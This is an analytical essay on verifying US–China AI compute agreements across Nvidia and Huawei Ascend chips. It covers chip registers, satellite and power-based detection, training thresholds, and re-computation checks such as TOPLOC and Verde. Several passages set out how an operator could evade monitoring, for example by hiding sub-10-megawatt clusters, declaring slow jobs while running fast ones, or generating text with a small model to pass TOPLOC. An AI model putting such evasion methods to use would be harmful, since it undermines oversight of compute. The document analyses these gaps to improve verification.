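A chip register would list every AI chip with its owner and location. In the version Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. The agreement would forbid transfers to outsiders by default, and any factory that inspectors can't track would have to stop production.

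This works for American-designed chips because so few companies make the parts. TSMC dominates both die production and packaging, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in quantity, and only ASML makes EUV machines. Inspectors could check one company's records against another's. An Nvidia Blackwell chip uses eight stacks of HBM, so if the memory makers had shipped 80,000 more stacks than the packaging plants could account for, 10,000 chips might be missing. Researchers already do a rough version of this from public information. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes estimates of how much advanced logic, memory and packaging the leading chip designers use.

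Each of these checks is harder to carry out on the Chinese supply chain:

- **Processor dies.** SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Millions of Ascend dies a month would take at most 20,000 of those wafers, so inspectors would have to separate AI dies from phone processors and other products. Huawei is also building factories of its own.
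- **Memory.** Half of the chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 are 950PRs, which probably don't use HBM. A register that started from HBM production would miss them.
- **Lithography.** SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet machines, so records of EUV sales reveal nothing about its output.

There are still few factories to watch. Inspectors would need to visit SMIC, Huawei's own plants, the memory makers CXMT and XMC, and the companies that package the chips. The list will probably grow, since Epoch AI expects two more Chinese companies, JHICC and Swaysure, to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030.

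Access is a bigger obstacle than the number of sites. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production as a last resort. The United States and its allies could probably force TSMC or the HBM makers to do this, but only Beijing could force SMIC to. Barnett classes a state's refusal to allow verification as reversible, and points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mutual distrust.

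But he classes losing track of new chips as difficult to reverse. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025. If Beijing agreed to inspections in 2030, inspectors would have to reconstruct years of production from Chinese records and then find the chips.

American officials don't have a complete register of their own chips either. Ansari observes that export controls depend on officials being able to verify who uses a chip after its sale and detect diversion through third countries, but that the controls don't give them the means to do either. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) includes draft rules for an AI chip notification requirement, which would be a step towards a register. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks on a chip's location, user and purpose that could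 start within about a year.

These measures would cover only chips subject to American export law. They could still help in negotiations with China, because Washington would have records to offer in return for Beijing's. Barnett suggests starting with a smaller exchange, in which each government tells the other where its major AI data centres are.

### What the present counts cover

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to show how much outsiders can already trace:

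| Owner | Chips (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified companies | 15.7 | 78% |
| China, as a group | 1.12 | 6% |
| Others, including unknown owners | 3.36 | 17% |
| **Total** | **20.2** | |

Koopmanschap and Barten give their figures in chips, but the unit is probably H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses to measure computing power. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't establish where they are. Epoch AI had identified data centres holding only 15 per cent of the total, though it was looking only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest and leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which would be a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

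The Chinese figure is the least informative. It covers a whole country rather than named companies, and it excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI inferred it mainly from sales of Ascend chips and of chips designed for the Chinese market. Epoch AI's newer, customs-based count gives China about 10 per cent. The two counts differ in date and method, but a gap of this size suggests that nobody outside China knows the total well. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese data as a lower bound and leaves China out of a chart of planned clusters because it had too little information.

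More production by Huawei will increase the uncertainty. Epoch AI can estimate who owns Nvidia chips by comparing Nvidia's disclosures about its largest customers with analysts' estimates and those customers' spending. Huawei discloses much less, and its expected output for 2026 alone equals nearly 80 per cent of the table's entire entry for China.

Chinese officials keep their own counts of computing power. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería a los* (2026) reports that Inner Mongolia had 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, almost four times as much as two years earlier. The Horinger New Area, a district with 62 data-centre projects at various stages, had about 150,000 petaflops, of which 146,000 were mainly for AI.

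These figures come without a number format, which makes them hard to use. The AI computing power in Horinger equals about 148,000 H100s if the officials counted 16-bit operations, but only 74,000 if they counted 8-bit operations. They probably counted 16-bit operations, because Epoch AI puts Huawei's data centre there at 160,000 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, which is more than the official total for the district. A shared register would need an agreed unit before anybody could add up the entries.

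### Finding data centres by satellite and power use

Huawei's Horinger data centre is a good test of what outsiders can learn without access to a site. Epoch AI usually finds data centres through company announcements, news reports and databases, then studies them in satellite images. At Horinger it identified and measured the cooling towers, then calculated how much heat they could remove. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so cooling capacity indicates how much power the site can use.

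The images also show roughly when each building started operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the first building's opening to June 2025, when coloured streaks in an image showed that the cooling fans were turning. By August 2026, two more buildings were running, and the site had 170 megawatts for its computing equipment and an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents.

Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes how Epoch AI checked a capacity estimate of 286 megawatts, which was based on the cooling equipment on four buildings, one of them not yet running. The substation could supply 304 megawatts and the backup generators 230, so the estimate was about right.

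Satellite images don't show which chips are inside the buildings. Epoch AI inferred that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs from Huawei's disclosures and estimates of chip sales. According to SemiAnalysis figures cited by Xataka, Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient, so the same buildings could hold roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents if they were filled with Nvidia's chips instead. The images also don't show how full the racks are, so Epoch AI assumed about 76 per cent occupancy, based on a reported figure for the district.

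Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. A building that produces this much heat needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. In a test they cite, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. They acknowledge that their estimate rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

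Since the limit depends on heat, it applies to Ascend chips at the same power but at a lower level of computing power. None of these sources gives the Ascend equivalent, but dividing Epoch AI's estimates of computing power at Horinger by its estimates of power for the equipment gives an approximate figure:

| Chips | H100-equivalents at 10 megawatts |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | about 10,000 |
| Ascend 910C, with some 910Bs (Horinger in 2026) | about 4,800 |
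| Ascend 950DT (building due at Horinger in 2028) | about 2,700 |

This agrees fairly well with Bruegel's estimate of Huawei's energy use. The 950DT comes out worst partly because the unit is based on 8-bit arithmetic for the 950DT and 16-bit for the 910C. The 950DT would also come out better if the new building were full.

The smallest Ascend cluster that satellites can reliably find therefore has a quarter to a half of the computing power of the smallest Nvidia cluster they can reliably find. Ascend clusters are easier to detect because Huawei's chips are less efficient, so this advantage will shrink if the chips become more efficient.

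Electricity records provide a second check if the power company or the government cooperates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough to examine one by one. The same estimate puts the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. A large, steady load doesn't prove that a site runs AI, because smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw power this way. The records also understate the computing power at sites where many chips sit idle. ABC Color reports an estimate from Tencent that Chinese computing centres use less than 30 per cent of their GPU capacity on average.

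Any count based on images also goes out of date quickly. Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً* describes an Al Jazeera investigation of a campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. The site was farmland and a small village in July 2025, and by the end of October 2026 the campus's first phase was in service with about 200 megawatts.

All these limits rest on the assumption that nobody is hiding a site, but Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

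### Thresholds that apply to any chip

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. Neither law specifies a make of chip, so a training run on Ascend chips counts the same as one on Nvidia chips.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 Ascend 950DTs for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. Assume that the cluster reaches 34 per cent of this peak, the share that the Shenzhen team achieved when it post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 910Cs:

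10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 × 0.34 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵

That is more than twice the European threshold and about a quarter of the Californian one. At 12 per cent, roughly where the Shenzhen team started, the total would be about 9 × 10²⁴, just under the European threshold. A regulator who knew only the number of chips and the length of the run could not tell whether the model had crossed that threshold.

The developer would need about 38,000 of these chips to pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Chinese companies claim to have clusters of that size. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-weight model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. If those chips were as fast as the 950DT and ran at 34 per cent of peak, they could pass the threshold in about ten weeks.

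A regulator can instead estimate total training compute from the number of weights in the model and the number of tokens it was trained on, without counting hardware. By this method, V4-Pro's pre-training falls slightly below the European threshold and that of Huawei's Pangu Ultra slightly above it. But the regulator needs honest figures from the developer, and has little to check them against if the training took place in China.

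The thresholds also determine how much outside detection can help. A 10-megawatt site full of Ascend 910Cs running at 34 per cent of peak would take about ten weeks to reach 10²⁵ operations and about two years to reach 10²⁶. A developer who wanted to exceed California's threshold on these chips in a few months would therefore need either a site large enough for satellites to find or several smaller sites linked by distributed training.

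Some proposed treaties would set much lower limits. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor clusters larger than 16 H100s, or about 32 Ascend 950DTs. Clusters that small are hard to recognize from outside, so enforcement would depend almost entirely on factory records, and therefore on access to SMIC.

### Keeping the supply chain concentrated

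Barnett calls the concentration of the chip supply chain "a governance asset that should be actively preserved". He recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment and argues that, at a minimum, governments should let it go only to countries that are likely to accept verification later. Scher and Thiergart argue that export controls on the chips themselves keep AI computing power in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to join an agreement for it to work.

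The objection is that export controls helped create the second supply chain by pushing work onto Huawei's chips. China was already developing its own chips years before the current AI boom, as Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes, but Nvidia dominated the Chinese market until the controls.

The objection applies better to controls on chips than to controls on the machines that make them. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, while a ban on lithography machines limits what Huawei can produce for them. Both encourage Beijing to build replacements, but only the equipment controls directly keep the Chinese supply chain small. Barnett's advice about supply-chain concentration concerns the equipment, so it would still make sense if Washington allowed more chip sales to China.

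Selling China more American chips would help with counting in one respect, because an H200 sold under licence appears in American records with a named buyer, unlike a Huawei Ascend. But for the next few years the H200s would mostly add to Huawei's uncounted chips rather than replace them, and they could add a lot. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, and argues for keeping the export controls.

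Equipment controls will therefore probably limit the number of uncounted chips, but they can't get inspectors into the factories. They may even make inspections harder to arrange, since Beijing has little reason to show SMIC's production records to governments that are trying to limit SMIC's production. An agreement would have to offer China something in return, such as equal access to American and Taiwanese records, or a promise not to use what inspectors learn to tighten export controls.

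## Checking what a data centre computed when the chips differ

Even if Beijing let inspectors in and they had a register of every chip at a Chinese data centre, they would still have to find out whether the chips had done only the work the operator declared. The most thorough check is to repeat some of that work and compare the results. But different chips give slightly different results for the same work, and the main tests of methods that allow for these differences used only Nvidia hardware. Power meters, network monitors and cameras depend much less on who made the chips, but they reveal much less about what the chips computed.

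### Repeating part of a training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors could check large training runs by repeating parts of them. Each chip's firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of the run, containing the training data, the settings and regular checkpoints (saved states from which training can resume). Inspectors would pick chips at random and ask the developer which run each snapshot came from. They would then retrain from an earlier checkpoint to see whether they got the same weights. A developer who had secretly trained another model would have snapshots that no declared run could produce.

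If the snapshots are honest, inspectors don't need to look at many chips:

chance of catching a forbidden run = 1 − (1 − share of chips it used)^(number of chips inspected)

If the forbidden run used a tenth of the chips, inspecting 44 would give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

The retraining is also practical. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took at least 350,000 updates to pre-train, and a checkpoint of its weights and running averages is about 19 terabytes. Saving one every 1,000 updates would fill nearly 7 petabytes, which is a lot of storage, but a company that can afford the chips could easily afford it. If the whole run took six weeks on 10,000 Ascend 910Cs, inspectors with 1,000 of the same chips could repeat 1 per cent of it in about four days.

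Re-running confirms that the declared jobs took place, but inspectors also need to know that no others did. Scher and Thiergart describe how an operator could account for its chip time by listing every job, letting inspectors verify the list, and showing that too few chip-hours were left over for a forbidden run. The margin for error can be small. In the earlier example, 10,000 Ascend 950DTs running for 90 days performed about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the operator could not account for 5 per cent of that time, the chips could have performed 1.3 × 10²⁴ undeclared operations. That is far below the European threshold but above the limit of 10²⁴ in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted.

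The accounts also depend on how fast each job ran. This is hard to judge on Huawei's chips because, as the Shenzhen team found, better software can nearly triple the speed. A developer could declare the slow version of a job, secretly run the fast one, and have about two-thirds of the chip time left for something else. Repeating the declared job would not expose this, because both versions would produce almost the same weights.

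### Why two chips disagree

Rounding makes the order of addition matter. The common 16-bit format bf16, for example, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

In the first sum, the chip rounds 257 down to 256 twice. In the second, it adds the ones together first and loses nothing. Chips usually keep more digits than this while they add, which makes the errors smaller but does not remove them.

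How a chip splits a long sum among its many arithmetic units depends on its design. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verde* that even on one chip, arranging the same data differently in memory can change the order of addition. The split also depends on the kernel. The Ascend attention kernel by Lin and colleagues works in larger blocks than Nvidia's standard one, so it groups the same numbers differently.

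Inspectors therefore can't expect an exact match from another make of chip. That rules out the easiest comparison, which uses a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing one digit in a model's weights gives a completely different hash, so an honest Ascend run checked on Nvidia chips would fail the comparison, as a fraudulent one would. The numerical differences can also build up during training, and during inference a tiny one can change one token and then all the text that follows.

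### Using the same type of chip

The obvious remedy is for inspectors to use the same type of chip as the data centre, with the same kernels and software version, and to divide the work in the same way. American inspectors would need a cluster of Ascends, probably one for each generation still in use. The United States would also have to exempt the inspectors from its export rules, since the Commerce Department warned in 2025 that using Ascends anywhere could break them. Chinese inspectors would need Nvidia chips that the United States restricts.

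The cluster would have to be somewhere both sides trusted, because re-running a job requires access to the developer's weights, data and code. Scher and Thiergart propose a data centre that all parties consider secure enough to prevent leaks, but call this "a tall order".

### Accepting results that are close enough

Inspectors could instead allow small differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this for inference. As a model generates text, the operator records the 128 largest values in its last layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them to 258 bytes, or about 8 gigabytes per billion tokens. An inspector then runs the finished text through the same model and compares the values. This is much faster than generating the text, because the inspector can process all the tokens at once, as in prefill.

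The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. A chip stores each number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The output fails the check if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the digits are too far apart.

| What Ong and colleagues compared | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model on A100 and RTX 4090 chips | At most 20 |
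| Same model with different attention kernels | At most 28 |
| Same model with a secretly altered prompt | At least 67 |
| Different models | At least 125 |

The check made no mistakes in these tests, but both chips are Nvidia's. An honestly used Ascend might or might not stay under 38 too. Inspectors can't choose a fair limit until somebody measures it. Number formats make this harder. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference. Older Ascends can't use the formats DeepSeek published V4 in, so they run a converted version, and an inspector would have to use the same conversion.

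Tolerance also lets some cheating go undetected. The method cannot detect an operator who writes text with a small model and uses the declared large model only to compute the recorded values. Under a treaty, an operator could declare an inference service that needs many chips, run it on fewer in this way, and use the spare chips for a forbidden job. Slight fine-tuning is also hard to detect.

The method has had some practical use. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model whose developers generated text for its training on computers they did not trust. They checked this text with TOPLOC up to 100 times as fast as the computers produced it, and could save more time by checking only random batches. Checking the training updates is harder. Some schemes allow small differences between checkpoints, but Arun and colleagues note that other researchers have demonstrated many practical attacks on these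 schemes.

### Making the results identical

Another option is to make every chip add in the same order, as Arun and colleagues' RepOps library does. For each entry in a matrix product, the chip adds the terms one after another in a fixed order. It can still work on many entries at once without changing the result, because each entry is a separate sum.

If honest results are identical, inspectors can use hashes again. In Verde, a system from Arun and colleagues, two parties run the same training job and save hashes as they go. If their final hashes differ, a referee finds the first update on which they disagreed, then the first operation in that update on which they disagreed, and recomputes only that operation. The referee's work takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If each party keeps 20 checkpoints, it has to repeat less than 6 per cent of its run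 to settle a dispute.

The fixed order makes the chips slower. Arun and colleagues measured the extra running time on Nvidia chips:

| Model | Chip | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

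The slowdown would affect the developer's whole training run, not only the part that inspectors repeat. If training took 67 per cent longer, a six-week run would take ten weeks. The slowdown for a frontier model would probably be much greater, because RepOps uses 32-bit numbers, while DeepSeek's training framework does much of its arithmetic in 8 bits. RepOps also works only when each party runs the whole job on a single chip. Extending it to a cluster would require thousands of chips to combine their gradients in a fixed order.

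RepOps consists of CUDA kernels, so somebody would have to write a version for CANN. Even then, the results might not match, because an AI chip's matrix unit adds several products in one step, in an order that software generally can't change. If Nvidia's and Huawei's units use different orders, getting identical results would require using slower parts of the chips or building new hardware.

Arun and colleagues have shown that RepOps can give identical results on ordinary processors and GPUs for some Llama models. This could still be very useful between rivals, because a referee could settle a dispute over one operation by rerunning it on an ordinary processor that both governments trusted.

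Arun and colleagues also describe a method by Srivastava and others, in which the developer calculates with extra precision and records certain rounding decisions so that an inspector can repeat the same rounding. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, roughly a thousandth the size of V4-Pro, this produced 18 megabytes of records per update, which would add up to about 6 terabytes over 350,000 updates.

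A cryptographic proof would avoid the need to compare results from different chips, since anybody could check it on any computer. But producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original calculation. Proving one training step of a small network takes about 15 minutes, so proving 350,000 steps would take about ten years.

### Watching from outside the chips

Inspectors can also measure what goes into and out of a group of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers network taps and analog sensors that help account for computing power, and personnel-based checks such as whistleblower programmes. A tap could confirm, without revealing the model, how much data a group of chips exchanged. A power sensor could show that chips were working when their operator had declared them idle.

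Pre-training keeps network traffic heavy across the whole cluster, day and night, for weeks, while inference rises and falls with users' requests. Ansari cites classifiers that distinguished AI training from other computing with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. The classifiers used power use, network traffic and measurements from inside the servers, such as how busy the chips were.

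That accuracy is less useful for enforcement than it sounds. If one job in a hundred is a large training run, and the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of job, it would wrongly flag about five jobs for every large training run it caught. The tests also took place in cooperative conditions, and researchers have not systematically tested attempts to disguise a run. Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari reports that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training by power use.

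Scher and Thiergart prefer to make training physically impractical. Inspectors would let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. If the outside link carried 1 gigabit per second, sending one set of V4-Pro's gradients, about 3.2 terabytes, would take around seven hours, so 350,000 updates would take about 280 years. Text needs far less capacity, since 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, would use less than 1 per cent of the link.

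Better methods of distributed training could make this limit less effective. If developers cut the traffic a thousandfold, the 280 years would shrink to between three and four months, and inspectors would have to tighten the limit. Reinforcement learning is harder to restrict because much of the work is inference, which needs little outside bandwidth. INTELLECT-2's developers ran the inference on computers around the world, connected over the internet, so restricted groups of chips could still do much of the post-training for a forbidden model.

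A limit designed for Nvidia's systems would also be a poor fit for Huawei's. A cap of 128 chips would force Huawei to split up its 384-chip CloudMatrix. Yet those 384 chips have only as much computing power as about 300 H100s, while 128 of the chips Nvidia is shipping in 2026 have as much as about 500 on average, by Epoch AI's estimates. A fair limit would have to count computing power instead of chips.

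None of these tests used Ascend systems. The classifiers were trained on data such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset, from a cluster with Nvidia chips. They might give wrong results on an Ascend cluster, since the Shenzhen team's chips spent 52 per cent of their kernel time communicating. Retraining a classifier on Ascend data would be much easier than writing a new set of kernels, but Huawei or one of its customers would have to provide the data.

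Cameras and inspectors work the same way at any site, and can confirm that nobody has removed chips, added cables or bypassed a meter. Of the eight treaty proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven included on-site inspectors, five included tamper-proof cameras, four included off-chip measurements and three included re-running declared work. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether off-chip methods can cover every case in which a chip lacks its own security features.

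### Equipment that both sides could trust

Shavit's snapshots come from the chip's own firmware, which on an Ascend is Huawei's. American inspectors would have no easy way to tell whether the firmware left something out. China expressed a similar suspicion when it accused Nvidia of hiding a backdoor in the H20. Petrie and colleagues argue that rivals could share a monitoring device only if its design were open source, anyone could audit it, and it could resist tampering by a state.

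Simple devices come closest to meeting these conditions today. Both countries can make the parts for a power meter on old production lines, and an engineer can take one apart and understand all of it, which is not true of a processor with tens of billions of transistors. The two governments could build 20 identical meters, let each side choose five to take apart, and install the rest. If one side had rigged half of them, the other would have a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one. A network tap would be more contentious, because a model's secrets pass through it. The host would want proof that the tap could report only totals.

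Separate stacks might even help with trust. Beijing can inspect Huawei's designs and factories, so it has less reason to fear an American backdoor in its own data centres and might be more willing to let foreigners put meters around them. Verde also guarantees a correct result only if at least one party is honest, so it works best with parties that are unlikely to collude. American and Chinese operators would be unlikely to collude, and their clusters would be less likely to share a hidden fault than two clusters with chips from the same maker.

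A state that secures its own hardware protects itself from spying, but doesn't reassure its rival that it isn't cheating. Beijing's confidence in Ascend chips gives Washington no reason to trust a snapshot from one. The two clusters can check each other's work only if their results are comparable, and using different chips makes them difficult to compare.

Designing verification tools for both stacks would also be expensive, though more so for some methods than others. The same power meter works at both kinds of site, but reproducible kernels, tolerances and snapshot firmware need a version for each chip design. Huawei's engineers would have to write theirs while still fixing CANN. Some of this work would be needed even without the split, since Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips also need their own versions. Still, the split probably makes verification harder overall, because the checks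 that reveal most about a computation also depend most on the chip.

Barnett sees two more drastic options if governments can't trust the monitoring. Governments could give each other full visibility into what their chips are running, or switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. Switching them off works for any make of chip, but it stops permitted inference too, so governments would probably accept it only in an emergency.

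### The US–China AI dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to start a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 10 November, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, a topic China's public summary did not list. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, or what either side should do after a warning.

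Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump announced "joint guardrails", but Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, gives no details of them.

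In these reports, neither the leaders nor Bessent mentions verification. The methods above would help little with the military promise, since neither a power meter nor a repeated calculation can show whether an officer approved a strike. They would be more useful for testing models before release. If one government shared its test results, the other would want to know that the tested model was the one in use, and if the operator cooperated, a check like TOPLOC could help confirm this.

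Verification may have a better chance in unofficial talks between experts. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, credits years of such talks with preparing the 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons (KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026)). EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has said cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. One such exchange could be a joint measurement of how much results from the same model differ between Ascend and Nvidia chips. Neither side would have to reveal a secret, because DeepSeek's V4 already runs on both and its weights are public. The measurement would give inspectors the figures they need to set a tolerance.
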